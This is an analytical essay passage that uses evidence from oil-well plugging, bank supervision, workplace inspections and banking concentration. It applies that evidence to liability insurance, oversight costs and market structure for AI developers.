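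*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of the wells changed hands in a typical year, and low-earning wells were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than idle wells that had not been sold.

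The buyer's size mattered too. Idle wells that a large company sold to a small one were about 9 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells a large company kept. Compared with that same group, wells that small companies kept were about 4 points less likely to be plugged, and wells that one small company sold to another were about 13 points less likely. Being small therefore explains only part of the difference, and the sale itself seems to matter.

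Some sales have a better explanation, since a small company with low running costs can keep a weak well profitable after a large one would have closed it. According to NBER, wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. Companies may also choose to sell the wells that are hardest to plug, and if so, some would have stayed unplugged whoever owned them.

California has tried to stop companies from selling wells to avoid the cost of plugging them. Since January 2024, state law has required the buyer of a low-producing well to guarantee that cost in full. Carbon Tracker, a research group that studies the finances of fossil-fuel companies, found that the law substantially reduced sales of such wells to companies that produce less.

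### Large companies can avoid paying too

Even a large company may not pay for harm caused by its subsidiary, because the law treats the two as separate. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only what it invested. Akey and Appel explain in a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019) that this protection may encourage investment and growth but also weakens the incentive to limit pollution.

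Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured that second effect after a US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% more at those subsidiaries than at others the decision did not affect. The subsidiaries of the protected parents seem to have spent less on equipment to reduce pollution, and there was little sign that they had simply produced more.

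Many large groups also have subsidiaries that own other subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research that associated each extra layer of companies with 39% more toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and a group might have more layers for other reasons, such as buying old factories. But together with Akey and Appel's result, it suggests that regulators should ask which part of a company would have to pay for harm.

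Some companies owe so much that regulators may be afraid to make them pay. Macey, Baer and Drall, in *Too Liable To Regulate*, give the example of Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 oil and gas wells when they collected their data. They estimate that plugging all the wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, while the company's revenue in 2023 was $1.05 billion. Pennsylvania agreed in 2021 to let the company plug just 50 wells a year. At that rate, plugging all its wells in the state would take roughly 740 years. Macey and colleagues think regulators hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt the company and leave taxpayers with the bill. They infer this from the regulators' behavior, which a shortage of inspectors or political pressure could also explain.

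Diversified is a large company by number of wells, and about a quarter of its wells came from major producers, including Chevron and EQT. A regulator that judged companies by size alone would have seen these sales as transfers between large companies.

### What carries over to AI

The judgment-proof problem affects AI developers of every size, but at different levels of harm. The table shows how much of a harm three hypothetical developers could each pay for.

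| Harm | Developer with $10 million | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $500 million | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 2% | 100% |
| $5 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 2% |

The difference between small and large developers matters most for mid-sized harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a few hospitals, because a large developer would face the full cost of its mistakes while a small one could pay only part of it. Size matters less for smaller and larger harms, since even the smallest developer could pay for a lawsuit over one customer's losses, and no developer could pay for a global pandemic.

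A developer's size still has some effect on how much care it takes to prevent a catastrophe. A precaution that lowered the chance of the $5 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society, $100 million to the richest developer and $10,000 to the poorest. If the precaution were a $10 million security system, the richest would pay for it and the poorest would not, but neither would accept a six-month product delay that cost $1 billion.

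These calculations apply only if a court would hold the developer responsible. A factory that spills acid is easy to blame, but if a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. A developer that expects to win such cases has little reason to worry about damages, however rich it is.

Owners can also lose more than victims could collect. A start-up valued at $2 billion might rent its computers and have only $50 million in the bank. A disaster that ruined its reputation could cost its shareholders the full $2 billion, while victims could collect $50 million at most. Its owners therefore have more reason to take care than if they could lose only the $50 million. That incentive is weaker if the company is already failing, because its owners have little left to lose.

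Evidence from other industries also gives a reason to watch which products large AI developers leave to other firms. A large developer could leave a risky product, such as a companion for teenagers or an agent that trades shares, to a small company that builds on its model, in an arrangement like Allied Chemical's with Life Sciences Products. The small company might also have an honest reason to offer the product, such as knowing the customers better, just as some small oil companies run old wells more cheaply.

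The comparison with oil wells is weakest for disasters that have never happened. Every well eventually needs plugging, and engineers know roughly what that costs, so a state can work out how large a bond to require. A regulator can't size a bond for an AI developer the same way, because nobody knows the chance that a given model will help cause a pandemic.

### Making developers buy insurance

Governments could require AI developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can see how much care the firms take, and less careful otherwise.

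Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which has assets of 50, must insure against the full harm of 1,000. An insurer that can check whether the firm takes the precaution would charge about 10 if it does and 100 if it does not, ignoring the insurer's own costs. Spending 5 on the precaution would therefore save the firm 90 on its premium. The firm could not afford the premium of 100, so it must either take the precaution or close.

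If the insurer cannot check whether a firm takes the precaution, it has to charge the same price either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from the precaution. Insurance could then make matters worse. A firm with assets of 60 would take the precaution without insurance, because spending 5 would save it 5.4, but it would stop if it were fully insured. The insurer could restore the incentive by making the firm pay the first 60 of any claim.

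Insurance cover need not always match the worst possible harm. In the example, a firm needs only 56 at stake to take the precaution. van ’t Veld and colleagues report that, in extensions of their model, even a mild insurance requirement could produce the best outcome for society, partly because it changes which firms stay in the industry. This is encouraging for AI if the most useful precautions are cheap, but less so if safety requires long delays.

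In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring a few major frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers would be barred from setting up their own insurers, because no outsider would then check their work. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but did not fund the research.

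Trout expects insurance to help more with catastrophes that hurt bystanders than with everyday product faults. Customers can punish a developer for a bad product by leaving, but the victims of a pandemic may never have been its customers. Insurers can also pay for safety research that every developer could use, and they can refuse to cover a developer that ignores their standards.

Insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Trout acknowledges that some have charged too little in order to win business, encouraged superficial compliance, or helped customers hide information. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, which is one argument for the mutual Trout proposes. But the developers it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

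Insurers in Texas could look up a driller's past violations, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to consult. The most common objection is therefore that nobody can price such unfamiliar risks, but the price does not have to be exact. An insurer that overestimated every risk in the example by a factor of two would charge 20 with the precaution and 200 without it, and the firm would still take care. Rewarding the wrong precautions would be a more serious mistake, because developers would spend money on them and everyone would feel safer than they were.

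The insurer also has to be able to pay. Macey and colleagues describe Indemnity National, which guarantees about 70% of the bonds for cleaning up coal mines in West Virginia. When one large mining company laid off its workers in 2020, state officials decided not to collect on its bonds because they thought the cost would probably bankrupt the insurer. An insurer of AI developers could face a similar problem if their models shared a flaw, since they might all make claims at once. A mutual insurer owned by five developers would also be unable to pay for a $5 trillion harm unless the government or other insurers backed it.

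Compulsory insurance can also shut out careful small firms. Shavell warns that firms with few assets may have to leave the market even if their work is worth the risk. An insurer has to charge for its own work as well as expected claims, and inspecting a small developer may cost nearly as much as inspecting a large one. Some firms cannot buy cover at all. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that M&K Oil, a family firm in Wyoming, tried several times to buy a bond and failed. The firm had to put up the full amount in cash, which can leave a small company short of money to run its wells.

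In Texas, losing small drillers did little obvious damage, because larger companies took over most of their production and had better safety records. Losing small AI developers could do harm that doesn't arise in oil production, such as leaving fewer people able to check the leading developers' work and giving the remaining companies more power.

Trout also discusses the worry that governments would use insurance as an excuse to avoid regulation. That worry is reasonable for the largest harms, because no premium could make developers bear the full cost and the government would still need to set rules in advance. For medium-sized harms, a requirement like the one in Texas seems more promising, but it would have to cover the small developers that Trout's proposal leaves out. Developers that give their models away would be the hardest to include, since they may have no sales revenue to pay a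 premium with.

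## What it costs to oversee many firms rather than few

An inspector needs time to learn how each firm works, so thirty small firms may take more inspectors than three large ones of the same total size. If the budget stays the same, each small firm gets less scrutiny. Bank regulation offers good measurements of this effect because supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, record the hours they spend on each bank.

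### How supervisors' hours rise with a bank's size

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016), in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, compared those hours with banks' assets. In their March 2016 slides, hours rise with assets to the power of 0.62 among banks with the same safety rating, so a bank with twice the assets gets about 54% more hours (2^0.62 ≈ 1.54). Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a blog post by the same economists, gives the increase as 62%, which seems to confuse the exponent with a percentage.

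Suppose one large bank takes 10,000 hours a year. A bank a tenth of its size would take about 2,400, so ten of them would take about 24,000, or 2.4 times as many as the large bank. If the supervisors got no extra staff, each small bank would receive 1,000 hours, about 42% of the usual amount for its size. In general, if a is the exponent, n equal firms take

n^(1 − a)

times as many hours as one firm of the same total size.

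Later versions of the study did not keep the figure of 0.62. In a working paper a month later, Eisenbach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.96 when they compared different banks and 0.68 when they followed the same banks over time. They also found an exponent of 0.7 for the fees that another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charges banks for supervision. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021), by the same three economists, provides a more useful measure by estimating how many hours of supervision banks of different sizes need to be equally safe.

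| What the exponent describes | Exponent | Hours or fees for ten small banks, compared with one large one |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent (March 2016) | 0.62 | 2.4 times |
| Hours spent, comparing different banks (April 2016) | 0.96 | 1.1 times |
| Hours spent, following the same banks (April 2016) | 0.68 | 2.1 times |
| Fees charged by the other regulator | 0.70 | 2.0 times |
| Hours needed for equal risk of severe stress (2021) | 0.52 | 3.0 times |
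| Hours needed for equal risk of failure (2021) | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| Hours needed for equal risk of very low profits (2021) | 0.76 | 1.7 times |

The hours supervisors spend on banks are a poor guide to the hours needed. The exponent would be the same whether they neglected every bank equally or watched every bank closely. Hours also reflect supervisors' greater concern about large banks, whose failure can damage the whole economy. In the 2021 version, Eisenbach and colleagues found that actual hours rise almost in proportion to assets because this concern roughly offsets the lower amount of supervision a large bank needs per dollar of assets.

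Supervisors spend more time on banks they already think are in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision look useless or even harmful. To estimate the hours needed, the economists therefore looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, and a small, well-rated bank gets less in the year after an examination because the rules require an examination only every two years.

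They found that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank would cut its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 5.3%. Severe stress means the bank fails or gets one of the two worst safety ratings. They concluded that breaking up large banks would increase risk considerably unless supervisors got many more staff.

Part of large banks' advantage may come from lending in many regions and industries, which may make them safer to begin with. The estimates do not separate this effect from efficient supervision. The study also leaves out banks with less than $1 billion in assets. The April 2016 paper found that supervisors spend more hours on groups with more legal entities, so large banks lose some of their advantage if they are complicated.

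### What happens when supervisors are short of time

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half. The hours supervisors spent on banks with at least $10 billion in assets rose by about 90%, after adjusting for size and risk, but hours spent on smaller banks fell by more than 20%. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift raised risk at small banks by more than it lowered risk at large ones. A government that mainly feared a collapse of the whole financial system might still accept that tradeoff.

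Hiring was also slow. From 2007, supervisors' workload grew faster than their numbers, and staffing did not catch up until about 2014. The study estimates that about 10% fewer banks would have got into trouble during the crisis and just after it if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with its 2014 staffing level.

A second study, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), supports the view that supervision lowers risk. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts gives extra attention to its own largest banks, so a bank that is among the largest in its district may get more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger banks. The study compared such banks and found that those among the largest in their district had steadier earnings and roughly 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans, without noticeably slower growth or lower profits.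 The results suggest that 20% more supervision lowers the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9% to 10%.

This is some evidence against the worry that regulators are lenient with the large firms they know best. But a district's leading bank may also be safer because it has loyal customers or weak competitors, and Hirtle and colleagues could not fully rule that out.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

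Workplace inspections allow a better test because regulators have chosen some sites at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, though both estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% and 8% to 51%). There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

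Despite its title, the study was not a full experiment. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick a comparison group themselves. The department still considers the study well conducted and rates its evidence as moderate. All the firms had a single site, and the comparison firms had to have at least 10 workers, so the results provide little evidence about the smallest firms.

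The same researchers later studied a true lottery for inspections, run by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, among 13,251 sites with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that paid for the research, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years. That result narrowly missed statistical significance.

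*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The estimates may differ partly because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the sites that had lost the lottery, which makes inspections look less effective unless researchers adjust for it. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Both seem good value, though neither includes what employers spent on making their sites safer.

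### Why inspectors skip the smallest sites

OSHA's exemption for sites with fewer than 11 workers may be sensible, according to RAND, even though the smallest sites have the highest death rates. A site with eight workers, each at five times the normal risk, would have as much risk to remove as a site with 40 workers at normal risk. An inspector could therefore prevent more harm by visiting any site with more than 40 workers at normal risk. Small sites also take more time per worker to inspect, because every inspection involves some fixed work.

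This assumes a visit removes the same share of the risk at both sites. RAND cites research from the 1990s that found inspections more effective at sites with fewer than 100 workers and no benefit at sites with more than 250. If a visit cut risk by 20% at the eight-person site but 10% at a site with 41 workers, visiting the smaller site would bring nearly twice the benefit.

In that research, inspections prevented injuries only if OSHA found serious violations and imposed penalties. Without penalties, they had no effect on average or made matters worse, perhaps because managers relaxed after a clean result. RAND also notes that death rates fell at least as fast at exempt sites as at larger ones, so ending the exemption might achieve little.

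### What compliance costs firms

Oversight also costs firms money. If compliance is mostly a fixed cost, strict rules will hurt small firms most and could leave the market to large ones. Trebbi and Zhang tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* by calculating the share of each firm's wages spent on tasks that regulations require. They found that the share is highest at firms with around 500 workers, where it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 2% of their wages on compliance, those with 500 workers would spend about 2.9% and the largest about 2.5%.

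A brief on this research from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, attributes the pattern to exemptions that protect small firms from many rules and to the money large firms save by hiring specialists. Mid-sized firms benefit less from either. The measure could understate the burden on small firms because it leaves out the cost of learning the rules and hiring outside lawyers, which may weigh more heavily on them.

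Small banks seem to spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large banks do. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators. The smallest quarter of banks reported spending 11% to 15.5% of their staff costs on compliance, depending on the year, compared with 5.6% to 9.6% for the largest quarter. ICBA's *CSBS* (2025), a summary by a community banks' trade group, reports a wider gap in consulting costs, with compliance accounting for about 50% to 64% of the smallest banks' consulting spending and 19% to 30% of the largest banks'.

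These figures are less reliable than records of actual spending. Only about a tenth of banks answered, and those that wanted lighter rules had a reason to give high estimates. Even the largest quarter included banks with less than $1 billion in assets, so the survey doesn't compare small banks with Wall Street banks.

Pollution control shows the opposite pattern. *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) analyzed more than 320,000 annual records from American factories between 1974 and 2005. After adjusting for industry, state and year, it found that factories with at least 1,000 workers spent between $1.91 and $5.49 more on pollution control per $1,000 of output than those with fewer than 50. The range is wide because 51% of the smallest factories reported spending nothing, and it is unclear how many of those reports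 were true. Factories that belonged to larger companies also spent more than independent ones of the same size.

Becker and colleagues conclude that lighter rules or weaker enforcement for small factories more than offset the fixed costs of compliance. Their results suggest that small factories take less care per unit of output, at least as measured by spending on pollution control. The results do not show how much each factory polluted, and some small factories may have had less pollution to control.

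Lighter rules can thus keep small firms in business at the price of less care. They may also encourage firms to stay small.

### What oversight of AI developers might cost

An AI developer's size probably affects the cost of oversight less than a bank's does. A bank with more loans gives its supervisors more to check, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes about as long however many users it has. If all oversight work were like this, overseeing ten developers would take ten times as many staff as overseeing one. But some of the work grows with use, such as checking how a developer handles reports of abuse, so the difference is probably smaller.

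The table gives a rough estimate for a developer that releases three major models a year. The staffing levels are assumptions, and each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads. A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument that its system is safe.

| Work | Who does it | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators | 4 | $1.6 million |
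| Auditing safety and security practices | Outside auditors | 2 | $0.8 million |
| Writing and updating the safety case | Developer | 6 | $2.4 million |
| Reviewing the results | Regulator | 2 | $0.8 million |

Overseeing one developer would cost a total of $5.6 million a year, not counting computing power. Three would cost about $17 million and thirty about $168 million. Even if the true cost were five times as high, overseeing thirty developers for a year would cost less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026.

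The burden on a small developer could still be severe. Excluding the regulator's share, the cost is $4.8 million, which is about 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 24% for one that earns $20 million. A small developer could reduce its cost by releasing fewer models, but the gap between small and large developers would still be far larger than the gap between small and large community banks.

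Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The table assumes eight outside overseers per developer, or 24 for three developers and 240 for thirty. Many of the people with suitable experience work at a few organisations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research. There are perhaps a few hundred such people worldwide, so overseeing thirty developers could occupy most of them. Governments could train more, but the Federal Reserve took years to expand its staff even in a much older profession.

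Evaluators also need the power to act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors can restrict a bank's growth, and OSHA can impose fines. Outside testers of AI models often depend on the developer for access, and the September 2026 White House accord is voluntary. The results from banks and workplaces may overstate what AI audits without penalties would achieve.

RAND's argument for skipping small workplaces applies to some AI harms. If chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice, an evaluator can prevent more harm by checking a chatbot with many users than one with few. But a developer with ten staff could publish a model that helps someone start a pandemic, and a regulator that chose whom to inspect by headcount or revenue could miss that developer.

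One solution is to test every developer's models briefly and examine only the most capable ones in depth. If a brief test takes a fifth of one person's year, testing thirty developers this way and giving five of them the full eight-person examination would take 46 people instead of 240. Johnson and colleagues offer some support for this approach, estimating that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing inspection sites better. However, OSHA had years of injury records to learn from, while a brief AI test might miss a new kind of danger.

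### Watching the suppliers instead

A government could also oversee the companies that supply computing power. If the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power had to report every customer that trained a very large model, the government could find new developers without searching for them. It could also stop a dangerous training run by ordering the supplier to cut it off. RAND suggests a similar shortcut for OSHA, which might save staff by dealing with a mid-sized firm's head office before visiting its small sites.

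Overseeing cloud companies instead of AI developers saves work only if there are enough developers. If overseeing one cloud company took ten times as much effort as overseeing one developer, overseeing five cloud companies would take as much effort as overseeing fifty developers. That would be wasteful if there were only three developers but worthwhile if there were several hundred.

Suppliers of computing power could make it cheaper to find developers, but would do less to reduce the cost of evaluating them. A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses without knowing what the finished model can do. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with far less training compute, so a reporting threshold low enough to catch such a model would probably also catch many less capable ones. Some suppliers, including Google and Meta, develop models themselves and would have to report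 their own work. Developers in China could use suppliers that an American rule does not cover.

Chip suppliers are fewer still, and controls on them could limit how many organisations can train the largest models. But a chip maker may not know who rents its chips once it has sold them, and people who misuse a small open-weight model may need only a home computer.

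## Whether concentrated banking systems have fewer crises

Economists have argued for decades about whether a country is safer with many banks or only a few. Having many could be safer even if supervising them costs more. Banking crises are a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe than workplace accidents are, because they are rare and can damage a whole country.

### Banks with something to lose

When an American bank fails, a government insurer repays the bank's depositors. For about fifty years, banks paid a fixed rate for this insurance no matter how risky their loans were. A bank could therefore keep the profits from a gamble and leave most of the losses to the insurer. Keeley (1990) asks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s.

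Keeley argues that increased competition led banks to take more risk. A bank that fails loses its licence, or charter, which was valuable while rules protected banks from rivals. As those rules loosened, banks had less to lose by failing, so they made riskier loans and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

Suppose a bank can earn 2 this year from safe loans, while risky loans have an 80% chance of earning 6 and a 20% chance of ruining the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth 20, safe loans leave the owners with 22 and risky ones with an average of 20.8 (80% of 26). If competition halves the value of those future profits, safe loans leave the owners with 12 and risky ones with an average of 12.8, so the risky loans become the better choice for them. The reasoning is the same as for judgment-proof firms, with future profits in place of assets.

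Keeley tested the idea in a 1988 draft, using 85 large American banking groups from 1970 to 1986. The published study linked falling charter values to greater risk. Other research on American deregulation has had mixed results. One study found that loan losses fell after the 1980s reforms, while another found that banks set aside more money for bad loans after the 1990s reforms.

### Borrowers who gamble

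Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, call the evidence "mixed" and argue that the theory overlooks borrowers. A bank with few rivals can charge borrowers higher interest, which gives them more reason to take risks.

For example, suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays 130, and the risky one has a 90% chance of paying 132 and otherwise pays nothing. At 10% interest, the firm keeps 20 from the safe project and an average of 19.8 from the risky one. At 25% interest, it keeps 5 from the safe project and an average of 6.3 from the risky one, because it repays nothing if the project fails. The bank may still prefer the higher rate, since it collects 112.5 on average instead of 110.

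*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, argued that the older theory had led regulators and central bankers to encourage mergers as a response to unstable banks. If Boyd and de Nicoló were right, those mergers could have made banks less stable.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two theories in 2010. Boyd and de Nicoló had assumed that a bank's loans all succeed or fail together. In practice, only some borrowers default, and the interest from the rest helps cover the losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 102 for every 100 it lends, has no capital, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. It can survive defaults on 7.3% of its loans if it charges 10% interest, but on only 1.9% if it charges 4%.

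Competition therefore makes borrowers safer but leaves banks with less income to absorb losses. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, a bank's risk of failure falls at first as the number of banks grows, then rises. Adding a competitor could make banks less likely to fail in a country with two banks and more likely to fail in a country with twenty, though the turning point depends on the model's assumptions.

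### Forty-seven crises

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, tested the theories on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. They counted a crisis as systemic if it met any of four conditions:

- The authorities took emergency measures, such as freezing deposits.
- The government nationalised banks on a large scale.
- Bad loans and other non-performing assets reached 10% of all bank assets.
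- Rescues cost at least 2% of GDP.

There were 47 such crises. On average, a country's three largest banks held 72% of its bank assets, but the share ranged from 19% in the United States to 100% in several African countries.

More concentrated banking systems had fewer crises. Raising concentration by one standard deviation lowered the estimated annual chance of a crisis by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average of 4%. Lowering the annual chance from 4% to 3% would reduce the chance of at least one crisis in a decade from 34% to 26%.

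The result held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, inflation and other conditions, and when they left out small countries, sub-Saharan Africa or the large rich economies. A crisis can change concentration by closing banks or forcing them to merge, so they also ran a test using each country's concentration at the start of the data. This test included only 20 crises, but concentrated systems still had fewer. They found no sign that crises in concentrated systems cost more, which is some evidence against the worry that these systems have rarer but larger crises.

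Keeley's theory would explain why concentrated systems had fewer crises if those systems also had less competition, but the other results do not fit the theory. Crises were more common in countries that rejected more applications to open banks or placed tighter limits on what banks could do. They were less common in countries with more open economies. Concentration was still linked to fewer crises after accounting for these differences.

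Concentration and weak competition are different things. Three national banks may compete hard for the same customers, while hundreds of small banks may each be the only one in their town. Frontier AI looks more like the first case, with a handful of developers that compete hard.

The finding about competition is less secure than the one about concentration. Beck and colleagues say in a 2005 draft that their data on banking rules came from a 1999 survey, taken after the crises they were trying to explain. They argue that countries seldom changed these rules much, and that the few changes after crises mostly reduced restrictions.

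### Why concentration might help

Beck and colleagues suggest that concentrated systems have larger banks, which can spread their loans across more industries and places. A bank that lends only to wheat farmers may fail after one bad harvest, but one that also lends to shops and shipping companies can probably survive it.

Their evidence for this explanation is weak. The link between concentration and crises was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the size of a country's economy, and it weakened when they allowed for the average size of its banks. But the estimate shrank by less than a third in both cases. If big, diversified banks prevented crises, countries with bigger banks should have had fewer crises. The estimates instead showed slightly more crises in those countries, although they were too imprecise to mean much.

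Better support comes from countries that banned their banks from lending abroad. In those countries, larger banks were associated with significantly more crises, perhaps because a large bank confined to one economy cannot spread its risk. But Beck and colleagues had expected such bans to harm small banks most. In a comment published with their study, the economist René Stulz argued that they had probably found a separate cause of crises rather than the reason concentration helps.

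They also tested the idea that a few banks are easier to supervise, and found no support for it. The effect of concentration remained after they controlled for the number of banks. That seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve's experience that small banks need more supervision for their size. But the number of banks is a crude measure of how hard they are to supervise, and a large bank can be complicated enough to cancel the advantage of having fewer to watch.

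Stulz accepted that concentration did not seem to cause crises but doubted that it prevented them. A country's concentration changes little from year to year, so 18 years of data on one country contain much less information than data on 18 separate countries would. Beck and colleagues' result still held after a correction for this repetition.

Stulz also questioned whether fewer crises meant better banking. The seven countries with 100% concentration spent 11 years in crisis between them, while the United States alone spent 12. Stulz thought most of the seven would still gladly exchange their banks for America's. The experience of typical banks in these 69 countries also couldn't show what would happen if a giant like JP Morgan Chase failed. In 2005 it held nearly half of American banks' derivatives (contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates), measured by the sums the contracts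 referred to.

### What later studies found

Studies that included data from the 2008 financial crisis did not settle the question. In *Market concentration and the likelihood of financial crises*, Bretschger, Kappel and Werner (2012) used data on 160 countries from 1970 to 2009 to examine the separate ways concentration might affect the risk of a crisis. They found that some made crises less likely and others more likely, with different effects in rich and poor countries.

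*Banking Concentration and Financial Crises* (Barrell and Karim, 2019) studied 19 countries, accounting for house prices and bank capital. Like Beck and colleagues, it found fewer crises in concentrated systems. It also found fewer crises where banks had more market power, which supports Keeley's theory and contradicts the earlier result on competition.

The answer may depend on how researchers measure competition and stability. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová compared 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the choice of measures systematically affected the results. A study of how close each bank is to failure can reach a different answer from a study of national crises even if both are sound, because many banks can become slightly safer while the chance that they all fail together rises.

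Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens found in *Bank competition and stability* that competition increases banks' fragility more in countries with generous deposit insurance than in those without it. This fits Keeley's account, in which competition is dangerous because someone else pays for the banks' losses. It also suggests that a government could reduce the danger by changing who pays instead of limiting the number of banks.

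### Too big to fail

A government may rescue a large bank because its collapse would hurt everyone else. If lenders expect a rescue, they have little reason to charge the bank more for taking risks.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing, in which case its lenders would lose half their money. To earn an average of 2%, they have to charge 4.7% interest. If the bank takes more risk and its chance of failing rises to 10%, they have to charge 7.8%. Lenders who are certain of a rescue can charge 2% in both cases, so the bank keeps the gains from the extra risk and taxpayers bear much of the loss.

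Large banks may also offset the safety they gain from diversification. *Bank Concentration and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2003) describes research by John Boyd and David Runkle on 122 American banking groups. The larger groups had steadier returns on their assets but failed somewhat more often between 1971 and 1990, because they had borrowed more and earned less. In Gan's model of AI developers, safer conditions similarly lead developers to go faster.

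The expectation of rescue could also make concentrated systems look safer than they are. At the conference where Beck and colleagues presented their work, Philipp Hartmann suggested that governments are more likely to protect a large part of the banking system when it is concentrated, which lowers the number of crises in the data. A large enough rescue would still count as a crisis, but if depositors stay calm because they expect a rescue, no crisis is recorded, even though the banks may be taking more risk. De Nicoló and colleagues found in 2003 that the five largest banks tended to be more fragile in concentrated systems, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

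Having many small banks does not remove the problem. A government that would let one small bank fail may have to step in if fifty fail at once. Each bank then has a reason to make the same loans as the others, because it is more likely to get help if they all fail together.

### Banks that fail together

Sensible banks can become too similar even when they don't expect to be rescued. Wolf Wagner showed in 2010 that diversification can make each bank safer while making it more likely that they all fail together.

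Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, mortgages and farm loans. In any year, each kind independently has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 10% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 30%. A bank fails if it loses more than 8% of its assets. The table compares two cases. In the first, one bank makes only mortgages and the other only farm loans. In the second, both banks divide their money equally between the two.

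| | Each bank specialises | Both banks diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversification more than halves each bank's risk of failure because a bank can now survive a small loss on one kind of loan. But the two banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together. If a joint failure does much more damage than two separate ones, the country may be worse off.

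In a related argument in 2011, Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May compared banking to an ecosystem, in which a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Before 2008, banks had bought similar assets and managed risk in similar ways. Haldane and May wanted regulators to consider variety across the banking system as well as the safety of each bank.

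The crises of 2007–08 and 2011–12 both fit this account. According to a World Bank blog post on bank risk, the first happened because several banks had too much money in American mortgages at the same time. Too much lending to indebted European governments deepened the second. Knowing the number of banks would have done little to help predict either crisis.

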